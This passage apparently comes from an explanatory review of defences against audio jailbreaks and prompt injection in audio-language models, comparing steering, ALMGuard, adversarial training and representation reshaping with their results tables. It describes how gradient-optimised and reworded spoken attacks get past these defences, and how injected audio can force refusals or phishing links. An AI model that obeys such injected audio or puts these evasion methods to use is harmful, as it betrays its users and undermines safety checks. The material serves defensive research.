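Adding v pushes the model towards refusal, but it can also make the model refuse harmless questions. Lin and colleagues therefore ran 100 harmless questions and found the ten directions in which the model's states varied most. They removed the part of v that lies along those directions:

v⊥ = v − UUᵀv

The columns of U are the ten directions. If v were (3, 4) and harmless questions varied only along the first axis, v⊥ would be (0, 4). The defence adds a tenth of v⊥ to the state in each layer while the model generates its answer.

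The typed sentence mattered. When Lin and colleagues used a vector computed from speech alone, by subtracting the average state for harmful questions from the average for harmless ones, the share of harmful questions that Qwen2-Audio answered rose from 52% to 84%. The vector may have led the model to process harmful questions as harmless and therefore answer them. That can't be the full explanation, though, because a vector pointing from questions the model had answered to questions it had refused raised the share to 91%.

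SARSteer itself did better. The table shows results on 250 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones with similar wording. The balanced score is the average of the share of harmful questions refused and the share of harmless questions not refused.

| Model | Harmful questions answered, before → after | Balanced score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% → 10.8% | 70.2% → 80.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% → 10.0% | 61.4% → 88.8% |
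| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0% → 31.2% | 71.8% → 80.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2% → 5.2% | 95.3% → 94.0% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0% → 30.0% | 71.4% → 69.2% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that only SARSteer performs consistently well across the newer models. That seems generous, since Voxtral-Mini improved by only ten questions and the balanced score fell on two of the five models. The method's main advantage is that it rarely makes models refuse harmless questions. With SARSteer, the last three models in the table each refused at most 1.6% of them, whereas a defensive prompt cut Voxtral-Mini's harmful answers to 2.4% but made it refuse 54% of the harmless questions.

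In the study, steering lowered the success rate of a gradient attack on Qwen2-Audio from 24% to 6%. But the model had answered 52% of the same questions when a synthetic voice just read them out, so the attack made it less likely to answer. Lin and colleagues suggest that the perturbation made the speech harder to understand. A test with such a weak attack shows little about the defence, especially since SPIRIT's perturbations, with a limit ten times as high, made the same model comply with most requests it had otherwise refused.

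Lin and colleagues also tested two attacks they call adaptive, both of which use text prompts read aloud. One of them, PAIR, repeatedly rewords a request, and steering cut its success rate on Kimi-Audio from 58% to 10%. They don't say that they optimised either attack against the steered model, so these results don't show how well steering would work against an attacker who knew about it.

AEGIS, by Liao and colleagues, intervenes only when a request looks dangerous. Even when audio jailbreaks succeeded on the six models they studied, the models' middle layers still contained information about the risk. AEGIS turns this information into a score, and a high score switches on small trained additions to the later layers that strengthen refusal. The method also worked on kinds of jailbreak left out of its training.

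### A protective sound

A defender can also push the model towards refusal from outside, with the attacker's own method. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, optimised one fixed perturbation to make a model refuse jailbreaks, and added it to every recording the model received. If s is the sentence "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request.", the loss is

L(δ) = −average over jailbreak recordings x of log P(s | x + δ)

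This is the loss for a universal attack, with a refusal as the target response. Jin and colleagues trained the perturbation on 50 harmful requests, each altered by three kinds of jailbreak.

Like GRM, the attack that divides sound by frequency, ALMGuard changes the spectrogram, usually in only 48 of its 128 bands. It chooses the bands that affect refusal most relative to their effect on transcription. The perturbation raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 6.9% to 8.7% with this restriction and to 26.9% without it.

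Jin and colleagues attribute the effect to "safety shortcuts", patterns in the input that trigger safe behaviour the model has already learned. That is plausible, but a fixed perturbation can force many kinds of response. AudioHijack made models send phishing links about as reliably as it made them refuse ordinary requests, so a forced refusal isn't strong evidence of a shortcut specific to safety.

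The tests covered Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni, Lyra-Base and Qwen2.5-Omni. The table gives the attacks' average success rates over the four models.

| Attack | No defence | Random noise | ALMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvWave, sound added after the request | 53.5% | 15.0% | 4.6% |
| AdvWave, perturbation over the request | 68.5% | 22.4% | 7.8% |
| Gupta and colleagues' universal sound | 29.3% | 15.4% | 1.9% |
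| Rewording with PAIR, read aloud | 39.1% | 35.5% | 26.3% |
| Persuasive rewording, read aloud | 41.2% | 42.9% | 36.0% |
| Typed examples of a model complying | 18.3% | 21.2% | 10.9% |

ALMGuard was most effective against optimised sounds, including Gupta and colleagues' attack, which it was not trained on. It was much less effective against persuasive wording. The jailbreak in such a request lies in its meaning, and ALMGuard's perturbation has to leave the words intelligible for ordinary users.

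With the defense, the quality of Qwen2-Audio's ordinary answers fell from 6.25 to 5.69 on a scale of 1 to 10, while Lyra-Base's rose from 2.81 to 2.96. Qwen2.5-Omni's score fell further, from 7.26 to 6.02, because Jin and colleagues had to use all 128 bands to get useful protection against the spoken rewordings. They didn't report how often the defended models refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A sound trained to cause refusals would be most likely to make models refuse these requests by mistake.

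Jin and colleagues tested ALMGuard against an adaptive attacker by repeating the AdvWave attack on LLaMA-Omni with the protective perturbation added to the input at every optimisation step. They report that ALMGuard cut the attack's success rate by 11.9% from its original 78%. That leaves 66% if they mean percentage points, or 69% if they mean a relative reduction. An attacker who didn't know about the defence succeeded only 3% of the time.

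ALMGuard still did better than the five other defences in this test, all of which left the attack success rate above 70%. Smoothing the waveform even helped the attacker, probably because optimising the adversarial audio against the smoothing made it more robust. Simulating room acoustics during optimisation has a similar effect on attacks played through a loudspeaker.

The study also offers a mathematical guarantee. With n training recordings, it states that the average loss on future jailbreaks exceeds the average training loss by at most

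√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

with probability 1 − α. This assumes that future jailbreaks come from the same distribution as those in training. An adaptive attacker breaks that assumption by searching for recordings on which the defence does badly. The proof also treats the perturbation as fixed in advance, although Jin and colleagues optimised it on the training recordings, so the formula doesn't strictly apply even to ordinary jailbreaks.

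### Training on attacks

Patching, steering and ALMGuard leave the model's weights alone. Adversarial training changes the weights so that the model gives the right response even under attack:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of L(F_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, F_θ is the model, L is the loss and y is the response the developer wants. The inner maximisation simulates the attacker by searching for the permitted perturbation that makes y least likely. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make y likely despite that perturbation. The two steps must alternate because changing the weights may change which perturbation is worst.

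Most of the computation in adversarial training goes to the inner maximisation, which searches for an attack on each recording. Ordinary training runs the model forwards and backwards about once per recording for each update. If the attack takes K steps, adversarial training needs about K + 1 such runs. Djanibekov and colleagues needed 600 to 800 steps to reach an 80% success rate on Qwen2-Audio, so training against attacks of that strength would take hundreds of times as much computation as ordinary training.

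On two workstation graphics cards, their attack took about a day for a category of about 30 requests. Even if that covered all three voices, each recording took about 15 minutes. At this speed, attacking 700 harmful recordings on each of ten passes through the data would take more than two months. A developer can use fewer optimisation steps, but then the model learns to resist weaker attacks and may seem robust until someone runs the optimisation for longer.

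According to the survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Alexos and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training on a smaller scale. Their system joins a Conformer, a type of speech encoder, to the language model FLAN-T5. They ran projected gradient descent on synthetic harmful speech and made the system safer than standard safety training did, but the survey gives no figures for the improvement. Training-based defences in general need expensive fine-tuning and a lot of data, according to the survey.

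Training only the audio encoder should be cheaper, because the inner attack, like Ziv and colleagues' encoder-only attack, wouldn't have to run the language model. The developer could train the encoder to give an altered recording nearly the same features as the original:

minimise over φ: average over x of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of ‖E_φ(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖² ]

E₀ is the original encoder and E_φ is the one being trained. Bhagwatkar and colleagues successfully retrained an image encoder, which makes this idea look promising. The loss doesn't include any response, so training with it could in principle protect against injections as well as jailbreaks. But it covers only perturbations within the training limit, and AudioHijack's artificial echo can change individual readings by far more than a small ε allows.

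### Separating harmful and harmless requests

Safety training without attacks takes much less computation, but it can make a model refuse harmless questions. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, tried to avoid this by training on pairs of similar questions, one harmful and one harmless. They took 700 harmful questions and had GPT-4 Turbo change a few words in each to make it harmless. For example, "How do I teach my dog to kill cats?" became "How do I teach my dog to befriend cats?"

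The method acts on the model's final internal state, just before it chooses the first word of the answer. Refusals by the Qwen models usually begin with "I", as in "I'm sorry". The score for this word is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state:

score("I") = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₚhₚ

Yang and colleagues asked the model to refuse the harmful questions and compared its average state with that for the harmless versions. From the difference they kept only the entries that did most to raise the score for "I". If s is the resulting vector and h₀ is the original model's state for a question, the training target is h₀ + s for a harmful question and h₀ − s for a harmless one. The loss is

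L(θ) = Σ ‖h_θ − target‖² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first part moves harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. The second part discourages large changes to the original weights θ₀, so that the model keeps its other abilities. Training took about 35 minutes on two data-centre chips.

The table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning on the same pairs, which teaches the model only the first word of its answer. Each cell gives the share of harmful spoken questions that got a harmful answer, then the share of harmless questions the model refused.

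| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reshaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 56.7% / 1.1% | 7.6% / 7.8% | 7.5% / 2.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.1% / 1.3% | 2.6% / 10.1% | 5.9% / 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.0% / 1.7% | 2.2% / 6.2% | 2.1% / 2.2% |

Reshaping raised the benign refusal rate by less than one percentage point on average. The matched questions also helped keep benign refusals down in ordinary fine-tuning. When Yang and colleagues replaced the harmless versions with unrelated harmless questions, Qwen-Audio's benign refusal rate rose from 7.8% to 18.1%. Reshaping barely changed the quality of ordinary conversation on the two newer models, but lowered it from 6.0 to 5.4 out of 10 on Qwen-Audio.

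The method seems to need a fair amount of data. Lin and colleagues used it to retrain Qwen2-Audio on only 100 samples and found no improvement. The model answered 52.4% of harmful questions after retraining, compared with 51.6% before. They attribute this mainly to the small training set, so their comparison is weak evidence about the full method.

Yang and colleagues tested only plain harmful questions, and list jailbreaks and adversarial attacks as a remaining risk. There is good reason to expect gradient-based attacks to be a problem, because the training raises the score for "I" at the start of an answer, and an attacker with the target "Sure, here is" optimises the sound so that a different first word scores higher.

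### What researchers tested

| Defence | Gradient attack | Adaptive attacker | Audio prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching (Djanibekov and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| SARSteer (Lin and colleagues) | Yes, but weaker than reading the question aloud | No, only text attacks read aloud | No |
| ALMGuard (Jin and colleagues) | Yes, three kinds | Yes, and about two-thirds of attacks succeeded | No |
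| Reshaping (Yang and colleagues) | No | No | No |

The low success rates in these studies mostly come from recordings prepared against one version of a model and then played to another. Someone attacking a commercial service could face this mismatch after preparing a recording on a public copy of its model. The rates are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed for someone who has the defended model, as anyone would if the developer published the defended weights or the protective sound.

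### When refusal is what the attacker wants

The empty last column matters because a third-party attacker has different goals from a jailbreaker. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a meeting, and an attacker has altered the recording to make the model answer "I can't help with that". A defence that makes refusal more likely for every input then helps the attacker. If the model would give this answer 10% of the time without the defence, and the defence multiplies the odds by seven, the chance rises to 44%.

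Selective defences should avoid this side effect, but only because they leave harmless requests alone. SARSteer removes the part of its vector that harmless questions have in common, and AEGIS acts when its risk score is high, so neither is likely to act on a harmless request such as one for a meeting summary. The attacker's response may look harmless too, so as such a defence gets better at leaving ordinary requests alone, it becomes less likely to interfere with an injection that resembles one.

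Lowering the threshold for refusal wouldn't solve the problem, because a voice assistant has to cancel timers and send emails when its user asks.

Reshaping might make it slightly harder for an attacker to force a refusal, since it moves harmless questions away from refusal. It's unclear whether it would affect attacks that force a false statement or a tool call.

Patching has a better chance in principle because it is meant to recover what the model would have done without the perturbation, whatever the attacker's goal. If it worked, the user would get the summary. But it depends on denoising having removed the attack from the cleaned copy. A denoising algorithm that mistakes AudioHijack's echo for normal room echo would leave the attack in that copy, and patching would then copy the attack's activations back into the model.
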